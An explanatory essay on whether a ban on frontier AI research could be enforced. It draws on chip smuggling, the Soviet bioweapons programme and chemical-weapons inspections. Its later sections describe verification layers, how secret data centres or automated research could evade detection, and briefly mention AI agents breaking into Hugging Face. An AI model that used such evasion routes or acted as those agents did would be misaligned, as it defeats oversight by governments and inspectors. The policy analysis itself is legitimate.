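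Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 study that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries often classify the same shipment differently.

The controls have failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but they may have reduced the number that got in. If Epoch AI's central figures are right, China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Chinese companies would probably have bought more chips in an open market. They could also legally rent computers in other countries, which the smuggling estimates leave out. Smuggling appears to have grown from 2024 to 2025, partly because stricter rules had made illegal chips more valuable.

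Smuggled chips are no more dangerous than legal ones. The main harm from the secrecy is that other governments know less about what Chinese companies can do. Based on Epoch AI's range of estimates, smuggled chips could provide from about a fifth to more than half of China's AI computing power.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty that would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions while negotiating the final text. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 and was destroying its stocks.

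The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme. The programme had existed since 1928, but according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, it was making so little progress by the late 1960s that some commanders wanted to close it. They thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology had also not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics.

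Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, helped change their minds. Scientists in the West were learning to transfer genes between organisms, and he wanted money for similar work. He argued that the Americans would use the new methods to make weapons. Colleagues remembered him saying that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not certain that Ovchinnikov said this, but most of the former weapons scientists he interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the decision.

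Soviet leaders expanded an already secret programme for military and political reasons, then signed a ban that nobody could check. The treaty therefore did not drive the programme underground or prompt its expansion. The American withdrawal may have made expansion more attractive by giving the Soviets a chance to get ahead.

The lack of inspections also meant that the United States could not prove it had ended its weapons programme. Soviet officials who toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. For years afterwards, the KGB told Soviet scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. Until 1971, the FBI and the army had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg calls the operation foolish but, after interviewing Soviet officials, doubts that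 it influenced their decision.

By the 1980s the Soviet programme had 40 to 50 research and production facilities. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work on drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, estimated that about 70,000 people worked in the whole programme, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 40,000 of them were at Biopreparat, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history puts the total at 65,000, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

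By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents as weapons. It had built factories that could produce thousands of tons a year if a major war seemed near. Its scientists had made bacteria that resisted antibiotics and had tried to combine viruses, although the weapons it stockpiled still contained unmodified strains.

Most employees were not supposed to know what the work was for. Managers told the public that the institutes did civilian research, and told many staff that they were developing defences against biological attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with about 4,200 staff, only 30 had clearance to know its real purpose. Others probably guessed, and one senior scientist later said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand.

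### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In early April 1979, workers at a military anthrax factory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, and spores drifted over the southern part of the city. At least 66 people died. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues report in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016) that people fell ill up to 4 kilometres away and animals up to 50. They sequenced DNA from two victims and found an ordinary strain with no sign of genetic engineering.

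Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that doctors might have saved more people if they had known. Inhaled anthrax often kills within days, but antibiotics can prevent or cure it if patients receive them early enough. Some of the deaths therefore probably resulted from the secrecy as well as the missing filter.

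The death toll is still unknown. The Soviet figures were 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses claimed about 105 deaths, and one article put the number as high as a thousand. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

The accident gave foreign governments their best early clue. After newspapers in Britain and West Germany reported an epidemic, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. The evidence was suggestive, but the Soviet Union could keep up its denials.

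Independent proof came only in 1994, when Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The paper showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound to the edge of the city, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would have been very unlikely to produce this pattern.

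The programme continued after the accident. The army closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. If the programme had been open, independent investigators could have examined the failed filter and warned other laboratories, but the government would not admit that the plant made anthrax.

Spies and satellites missed most of the illegal programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and had been expanding for nearly two decades when defectors revealed its size. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the effort he described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992 and supplied more detail.

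Exposure did not promptly end the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American leaders and diplomats raised it with the Soviet government up to 15 times in 1990 and 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and ordered it to stop, but left the officers who had run it in their jobs. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that nobody outside Russia could say when, or whether, the programme had ended, because three military laboratories remained closed to foreigners.

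Unemployed weapons scientists did not take their skills abroad in the large numbers that many governments had feared. Biopreparat's institutes lost thousands of staff in the 1990s, and Iran offered some of them as much as $5,000 a month, when senior scientists in Russia were supposed to earn about $100. Issues in Science and Technology reports that at least five went to Iran, while about 300 moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Most scientists apparently did not want to leave their families and friends, and foreign governments paid some of them to do peaceful research at home.

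### Chemical weapons and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gave inspectors access that the biological treaty did not. Each member must declare its weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the stocks and watch their destruction. They also visit ordinary chemical factories that handle dangerous ingredients. Any member can request a surprise inspection of another, although none ever has.

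The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members by July 2023, when inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed (OPCW, 2023). They had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. These had belonged to eight states, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the convention (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*).

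Inspectors can destroy only the weapons they know about. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, but the following year someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. The Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* reports that some states are believed to keep secret reserves.

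These violations killed people, but they involved far smaller quantities than the declared arsenals. A state can hide enough nerve agent for an assassination in a small bottle, but secretly storing thousands of tonnes would require guarded depots, regular maintenance and many workers, any of whom might reveal it.

Inspectors probably don't deserve all the credit, because many armies had lost interest in chemical weapons. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet general who described them as a secondary means of fighting once nuclear weapons existed. States may accept inspections more readily when they care less about what they would have to give up.

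Still, some evidence suggests that inspections matter even to a government that intends to cheat. In November 1986, when the Soviet Union was negotiating the chemical treaty and expected foreign inspectors to visit its factories, the Politburo began discussing what to do about its biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, it planned to destroy the stockpiles but keep the research and the production plants. The threat of inspection made the leaders want to remove the evidence that would be hardest to explain, while they expected to pass off the laboratories as civilian or defensive.

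### Comparing the cases

The table gives central estimates where they exist. The descriptions of demand are rough judgements, because nobody has measured demand for alcohol and biological weapons on the same scale.

| Case | Who took part | Demand | Visible equipment | State backing | Inspection | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in the United States | Millions of drinkers and many small sellers | Strong | Little, since stills are easy to hide | None | Police raids by a small federal force | 60 to 70 per cent of earlier drinking, on one estimate |
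| Bitcoin mining in China | An unknown number of miners at scattered sites | Strong | Power-hungry machines that owners could spread out | None from the central government | Local checks and shutdown orders | About half of earlier mining power |
| AI chips smuggled to China | Dozens of sellers and a few large diversion schemes | Very strong | Small chips, but large data centres | Resale is legal in China | Export licences and some checks on buyers | About a third of China's AI computing power |
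| Soviet biological weapons | 65,000 to 70,000 employees | Strong among a few officials and scientists | Large plants under civilian or defensive cover | Full | None until 1991 | A much larger programme than before |
| Chemical weapons | Eight states with declared stocks, and a few suspected cheats | Weak in most armies | Large depots and factories, but small reserves are easy to hide | Withdrawn by most states | Regular visits to declared sites | Small secret reserves and occasional attacks |

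In these five cases, the activity that continued underground ranged from a small remnant to a larger programme than before the ban. The cases differ in too many ways to show which feature determined how much activity continued.

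## Whether AI research could continue in secret

A secret AI project needs chips, electricity, skilled people, algorithms and data. Inspectors could probably find a very large cluster of chips, but a few researchers testing an idea on a small computer would leave almost nothing for them to find. How well a ban could work therefore depends on how much of the research needs large numbers of chips.

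### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest input to trace because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

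Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for the largest sites.

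*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require chip manufacturers and distributors to hand over several years of sales records. The paper expects these records to help expose secret state projects as well, because even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels. The large-scale smuggling of chips into China weakens that argument.

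The largest AI computers are hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), they contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Satellites can photograph their power lines and cooling equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that investigators could also study electricity use and customs records.

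Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could find most sites with about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts, if the owners were not trying to hide them. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary businesses, so detection quickly gets harder. The 10,000 figure comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Secret research could also be detected through the researchers, who publish papers, change jobs and have colleagues who notice when they disappear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. Under a research ban, a halt in publication would be weaker evidence of secret work, because researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too.

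Algorithms and data are the hardest inputs to detect. A new algorithm may be a few lines of code, or an idea that someone remembers. Scher expects that inspectors would also struggle to spot improvements in training data, and that these would be hard even to define in an agreement.

### Testing an idea and training a frontier system

A researcher can test a new method by training two small models that differ only in that method and comparing the results. Training a frontier system involves applying the best methods to an enormous amount of data, which takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

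DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took unusually little computing to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that it took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if it is right, someone with eight of the same chips would need about 40 years to repeat the training.

The ideas behind such models often took far less computing power to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they built on. He chose these models because they were among the best open ones and their developers had described the training in detail. He looked only at pretraining, the main stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each innovation,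 he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was.

About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. Researchers could also have developed about half of them with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, trained theirs on one machine with eight older chips. By Barnett's figures, that machine was less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

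Researchers could therefore have developed about half of the innovations Barnett studied on the 16 H100s that the 2025 draft treaty would let people keep outside monitored sites. The treaty would ban much of that research, but the police could not find it by counting chips. Barnett, who works at the institute that drafted the treaty, concludes that limits on computing power would not slow algorithmic progress much unless governments combined them with other measures, such as laws.

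Barnett's figures probably understate what the original researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and often leave later, larger tests to other people. He also had no access to the methods that companies keep secret. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully, so they could still need only a small amount of computing power.

Excluding the quarter of innovations that took negligible computation, the number of operations needed for an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical innovation would come from a laboratory with about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide than a smaller one.

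### Ideas that work only at large scale

Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier researchers had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the period's main improvements, and found that together these cut computation by a factor of only 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested still gave a total factor below 100.

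They argue that most of the difference appears only in larger models. In their tests, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design for processing text, at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 models, they estimate that even an early transformer would have been 352 times as efficient.

The other big gain came from a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88 per cent of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

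These are long extrapolations, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and frontier models have many billions. But the history of the second change supports the general point, because the earlier rule was wrong partly because it was based on small models. A secret group with a few chips could make the same kind of mistake, or discard an idea that would have worked in a larger system.

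Barnett and Gundlach answer different questions, and both can be right. A few people could invent the transformer on one machine, but most of its benefit came later, when companies trained far larger models. A small secret group could therefore have an important idea without realising it. To get the full benefit, the group or someone else would need a large cluster of chips, which inspectors are more likely to find than a single machine.

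### How governments could check

Scher describes 28 methods for enforcing a research ban. Eight would help find or discourage secret projects. Twelve would apply to organisations, such as OpenAI, that governments already know about and consider likely to do forbidden research. Five would check how known chips are being used, and three are meant to stop dangerous AI systems, algorithms and data from spreading. The table covers four of the main methods.

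| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | A secret project's existence, staff and location | Somebody inside has to talk | Reward programmes in other fields, such as finance |
| Inspection | Undeclared chips and records of forbidden experiments | Inspectors need to know where to look | International inspections of nuclear and chemical sites |
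| Code review by AI | New training methods in a known company's software | The company might withhold code, and the reviewer might miss something | Tools that look for bugs and security flaws |
| Chip monitoring | Whether known chips are training models or running approved ones | Inspectors learn nothing about hidden chips | Partial tools and designs that need more work |

Whistleblower programmes would be among the easiest measures to set up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

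He also recommends checking every large training run on known chips for new methods. A secret group could not then easily use its discoveries on a monitored cluster. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains come at large scale, this could make many secret discoveries much less valuable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Security features built into chips would record the chips' activity, separate devices would intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, could provide evidence of compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

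The three layers that depend on people could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. The three technical layers need much more development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also conclude that most methods would take years to prepare. In the meantime, they would rely on inspectors to count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any chips.

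Both reports focus on large computers. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which would cover frontier training but miss many of the experiments in Barnett's study. Governments could probably use these plans to enforce a limit on training well before they could enforce a ban on research.

Some of the equipment has been proposed but not built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device that would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the American government to speed up the development of verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements.

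By December 2026, government checks on AI were mostly voluntary and covered only known companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May, some before release, according to the Greek news site LiFO's *Google, Microsoft και xAI θα δίνουν μοντέλα AI στην κυβέρνηση των ΗΠΑ*. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

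International checks were even less advanced. American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency system for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but it was not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would require much more trust than sharing such warnings.

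### The problem of secret data centres

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for a research ban. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computation needed for dangerous AI falls.

The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to carry out two amounts of training. It assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. The smaller amount, 10^24 operations, is the limit in the 2025 draft treaty. The larger is at the top of the range that Barnett gives for frontier models in 2025.

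| H100s in the cluster | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | Almost impossible to find every one |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | Difficult |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Likely, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | Difficult to hide, though not impossible |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a month, and inspectors might well miss it. The same cluster would need years to train a system on the scale of the best in 2025. It is therefore a serious problem only if 10^24 operations are enough to train a dangerous system, or later become enough.

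Forecasters disagree about how much a determined state could hide. *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes an agreement between the United States and China to monitor nearly all AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's writers, says the forecasters expect investigators to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a country using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to build an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give the country a decisive advantage.

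The hidden share, 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips, is about 300,000 chips. On the table's assumptions, that many could complete 10^26 operations in ten days. The forecasters' estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on research being slow without far more computing power, and on the secret project learning little from other countries. If the hidden share were closer to Koopmanschap and Barten's million chips, the project would have about three times as much computing power.

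Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret buildings. This could keep the hidden stock of chips from growing, though it would not locate those already missing. Some of the missing chips would break down over time.

How long small clusters stay harmless depends on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of small models had improved less than a hundredfold in the 11 years to 2023, which suggests much slower progress for people without large machines. Their study leaves out more recent advances, such as training models to reason for longer before they answer. Even a partly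 effective research ban should slow the improvement further.

### When AI systems do the research

Scher thinks AI systems could be doing most AI research by the time a ban takes effect. If so, a secret project would need far fewer people, so fewer could report it.

Suppose that everyone who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. If 1,000 people know, someone will almost certainly report it within the year. The chance falls to about 39 per cent if 50 people know, and to about 10 per cent if only ten do. Each person's real chance of reporting may be much lower, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. Even so, replacing staff with software would make a report less likely, and Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to find a secret project.

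Automation would also make tracking scientists less useful. A secret laboratory now needs both experts and chips, but once an AI system can do the experts' work, someone with a copy of it needs only chips. Scher points out that such systems are easy to copy and that running one takes relatively few chips. He would try to stop developers from building or spreading models that can do AI research, though he acknowledges that nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

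Automated research could be easier to monitor than human research, but only if inspectors know about the chips it runs on. People have privacy and legal rights that AI systems do not, so fewer people would object if inspectors recorded everything a research system did. Inspectors could also use AI to read far more code and experimental records than they could check themselves.

### Who might break a ban

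Scher roughly guesses that 1 to 10 per cent of research effort would survive a ban, but he does not break this figure down by who would continue the work. He considers three possible violators: a state, a known company, and a small group of academics or other researchers with few resources.

Of those who might break a ban, a state could probably achieve the most. It could recruit its own experts, protect them from the police and perhaps steal models from companies. Scher doubts that the companies' security could withstand a well-resourced government. With thousands of hidden chips, a state could test many ideas and run copies of existing AI systems. With hundreds of thousands, it could probably train a model comparable to the best of 2025. Replacing the chips would be much harder, because according to Koopmanschap and Barten, no country can currently build a secret factory for advanced ones.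 Over a long ban, a state with a large hidden stock of chips is the violator most likely to reach superintelligence.

A known company starts with better researchers and more chips than most states, but it would struggle to hide a large project. Governments know its address, staff and suppliers, and under Scher's plan they could station auditors in its offices. The company might still do some forbidden experiments alongside its legal work, especially if it was unclear which experiments were legal. It could also save promising ideas until the ban ended. Secretly training a frontier model would be much riskier, because it would occupy most of a large monitored cluster for weeks and many employees would know.

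A small private group is the hardest to find and probably the least able to do harm by itself. It could test new algorithms on a few chips, and Barnett's study suggests that some of these could be important. It could not train anything close to a frontier system unless the computation needed fell enormously. Scher thinks such researchers would make slow progress unless they found a fundamentally new approach to AI. Some might also publish their work because they objected to the ban on principle, and this could reveal who they were. The greater danger may be that a state with a large secret cluster would use what they published.

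### The cost of enforcing a ban

Several of Scher's methods would burden people who had done nothing wrong. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that recorded what they did. They might need permission to start a project and to publish its results. Classifiers could scan what ordinary people ask AI systems for signs of forbidden research. Governments could also use lie detectors, although scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening staff.

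Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues add that checks could expose trade secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They propose limiting monitoring to large-scale computing, protecting confidential data, and requiring several parties to approve any action against a suspected violator. Fist and colleagues oppose setting up any regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

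The United States has already tried to control research ideas about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on how to design them is secret by default, even if the person who worked it out never had access to government secrets. In 1979 officials persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though its author had relied on public sources and interviews. They dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An AI research ban could lead to many more such disputes, because the same improvement in training methods might help a chatbot, a weather forecast or a medical scanner.

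Supporters of a ban reply that it would not affect most people. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban need not be particularly invasive because frontier AI currently needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity. It compares a ban to controls on nuclear weapons technology, which rarely affect anyone's daily life. It accepts that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years, but only if governments let chips and algorithms keep improving.

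This is a good defence of limits on large clusters, because a government can count chips in a few thousand buildings without reading anyone's email. It is a weaker defence of a ban on research, since many useful experiments need so few chips that the police would have to watch the researchers instead. Whether that would be tolerable depends on how many people they watched. Scher's figure is tens of thousands. Counting only the technical staff at the leading companies gives thousands, while counting every software engineer gives tens of millions. Governments already monitor the work of many people with access to military secrets, although those people chose jobs that required it.

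The number of undetected illegal projects would probably grow during a long ban. As building dangerous AI took fewer chips, governments would have to monitor smaller computers and more of their owners, or accept that more projects would escape notice. *Introducing Plan A* says some cheap measures could slow this trend, but that stopping it completely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". It therefore proposes using the agreement to make AI safe within a decade or two, before enforcement becomes so intrusive.

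## Whether hidden research would be more dangerous

Even people who think AI might destroy the world disagree about whether a pause would make that more or less likely. Scott Alexander describes one such debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). One point of disagreement is whether the research that survived a ban would be more dangerous than the research it replaced.

### Who would carry on

The people most worried about AI would probably be the first to stop. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who endorsed Senator Sanders's bill, for example, would presumably obey it. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warns that rules with enough loopholes would work like an honour system. People who worry about the risks might leave AI development while less worried people raced ahead, and protective measures would fall further behind. He finds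 it hard to say whether such a partial pause would do any good.

Suppose 8,000 careful and 2,000 careless people work on frontier AI, and after a ban 2 per cent of the careful ones and 20 per cent of the careless ones continue. That leaves 160 careful researchers and 400 careless ones. The careless share rises from 20 to 71 per cent, which is what opponents of a ban fear, but the number of careless researchers falls from 2,000 to 400.

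In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose predicts that a ban would also sort researchers by country, with the least cautious joining companies in countries without a ban, perhaps working remotely from home. She expects governments there to court investment while their rivals paused. She also expects illegal laboratories to appear in countries with a ban and train their systems on computers abroad. Goertzel and Pitt made a similar prediction about rogue nations. Both forecasts depend on some countries staying out of the ban or cheating. Belrose also opposes a worldwide ban, because she thinks the authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

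Some people who broke a ban would be careful. A scientist might carry on because she believed a rival state was close to building a dangerous system and she could build a safer one first. A secret state programme could also set itself strict safety rules, though no outsider could enforce them.

### What outsiders would no longer see

In an open field, reviewers criticise papers, other laboratories repeat experiments, and journalists and regulators ask about accidents. A hidden group loses most of these checks. Its members also have a reason to keep quiet about accidents, because reporting one means confessing to a crime. Soviet secrecy about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak probably increased the death toll, and drinkers under Prohibition had no safe way to tell good liquor from poison.

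Companies that do AI research legally can be secretive too, as OpenAI apparently was about the German wiki. But a government can require such a company to report its accidents, and it can punish the company for hiding them without closing it down.

*Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), a Montreal AI Ethics Institute report that draws on two workshops, considers a milder version of the problem. It proposes that reviewers score the risks of each AI paper by rating how likely each possible harm is from 0 to 5, multiplying that by a weight for how serious it would be, and adding up the results. If the average score was too high, a journal could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions.

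The report acknowledges that such norms could create a "black market" for research. Authors might publicise rejected work in other ways, and the work could become more dangerous without mainstream criticism. But most AI researchers belong to universities or companies and need respected journals and conferences to advance their careers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute therefore thought that few people with the necessary skills would use a black market, and that the risk was very unlikely to justify rejecting stricter norms.

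The report also questions whether underground research is worse. A rejected paper usually gets little attention, whereas readers trust a paper in a respected journal and may not look for its faults. The report gives the example of a study that claimed to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs. Publication made the study look legitimate, and it received wide media coverage even though leading researchers debunked it.

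These arguments have no data behind them, and they concern journals rather than criminal law. An author whose paper is rejected can post it online the same day, so evasion is much easier than under a ban, and there is little need to hide. The argument about careers should be stronger under a ban, since a university would dismiss a researcher who broke the law, but it fails for scientists in a secret state programme, whose promotion depends on the hidden work. The argument about attention applies only to ideas that need readers, so it does not cover a dangerous AI system, which could do harm even if nobody had heard of it.

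### Safety research during a ban

AI safety researchers mostly work by testing an idea on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Belrose argues that a pause would break this cycle by confining them to old systems. She treats the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a kind of natural pause. Safety researchers then had no general-purpose system to study, so they relied on theory and small experiments. In her view, they achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. She also expects that safety projects would need official approval during a pause, in case they made AI more capable, and that this would slow them down.

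The comparison is imperfect because researchers who stopped at the level of 2026 would still have systems far more capable than anything available before 2020. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face showed that nobody fully understands those systems. Belrose wrote in 2023 that people could already control GPT-4 fairly well and had little left to learn from it, but that would be hard to say of the agents of 2026.

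The effect on safety research depends more on the wording of the law than on the pause itself. Safety researchers often retrain a model to see whether a fault goes away, which the pause in the American bill seems to forbid for large models. AI companies also employ many safety researchers and pay for their computers out of sales and investment, so if investors left, governments would have to replace the money. A ban that exempted and funded safety work might even speed it up, because researchers now making AI more capable would need other jobs. But safety and capability research overlap so much that an exemption would also be an obvious loophole.

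### Smaller, poorer and slower

A hidden group cannot advertise for staff, raise money openly, or sell its system to millions of customers. It also cannot easily learn from other hidden groups. Discoveries often build on earlier ones, and today an AI researcher can read about a breakthrough the morning after it is made. If a hidden group keeps its breakthrough secret, every other group has to make the same breakthrough before it can go further.

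*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a conversation, held after the attack on Hugging Face, between an advocate of a pause and antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs. Antra doubts that a lack of money would stop hidden groups, because an AI system can benefit its owner in complete secrecy, while a nuclear weapon is of little use unless other people know about it. A group that could not sell its system might still use it to trade shares or plan a political campaign.

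Antra also thinks that small groups now skip much promising research because they expect the big companies to do it first, and that a ban would make this research worth doing by removing those competitors. Antra guesses that a ban on training new systems would hold for no more than three or four years, but offers no calculation. The advocate replied that governments could write better rules if they worked them out before a crisis, and that smaller AI systems could keep developing legally, but still became more wary of a pause.

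Open research is dangerous too, because companies that compete for customers have a reason to spend less time and money on safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list industries where this happened, including American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. They argue that companies did this because other people bore the cost of accidents, and stopped when regulators made the companies bear it. If they are right, open research is safer than hidden research mainly because somebody can regulate it, and much of that advantage disappears where nobody does.

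### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution when n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

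A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

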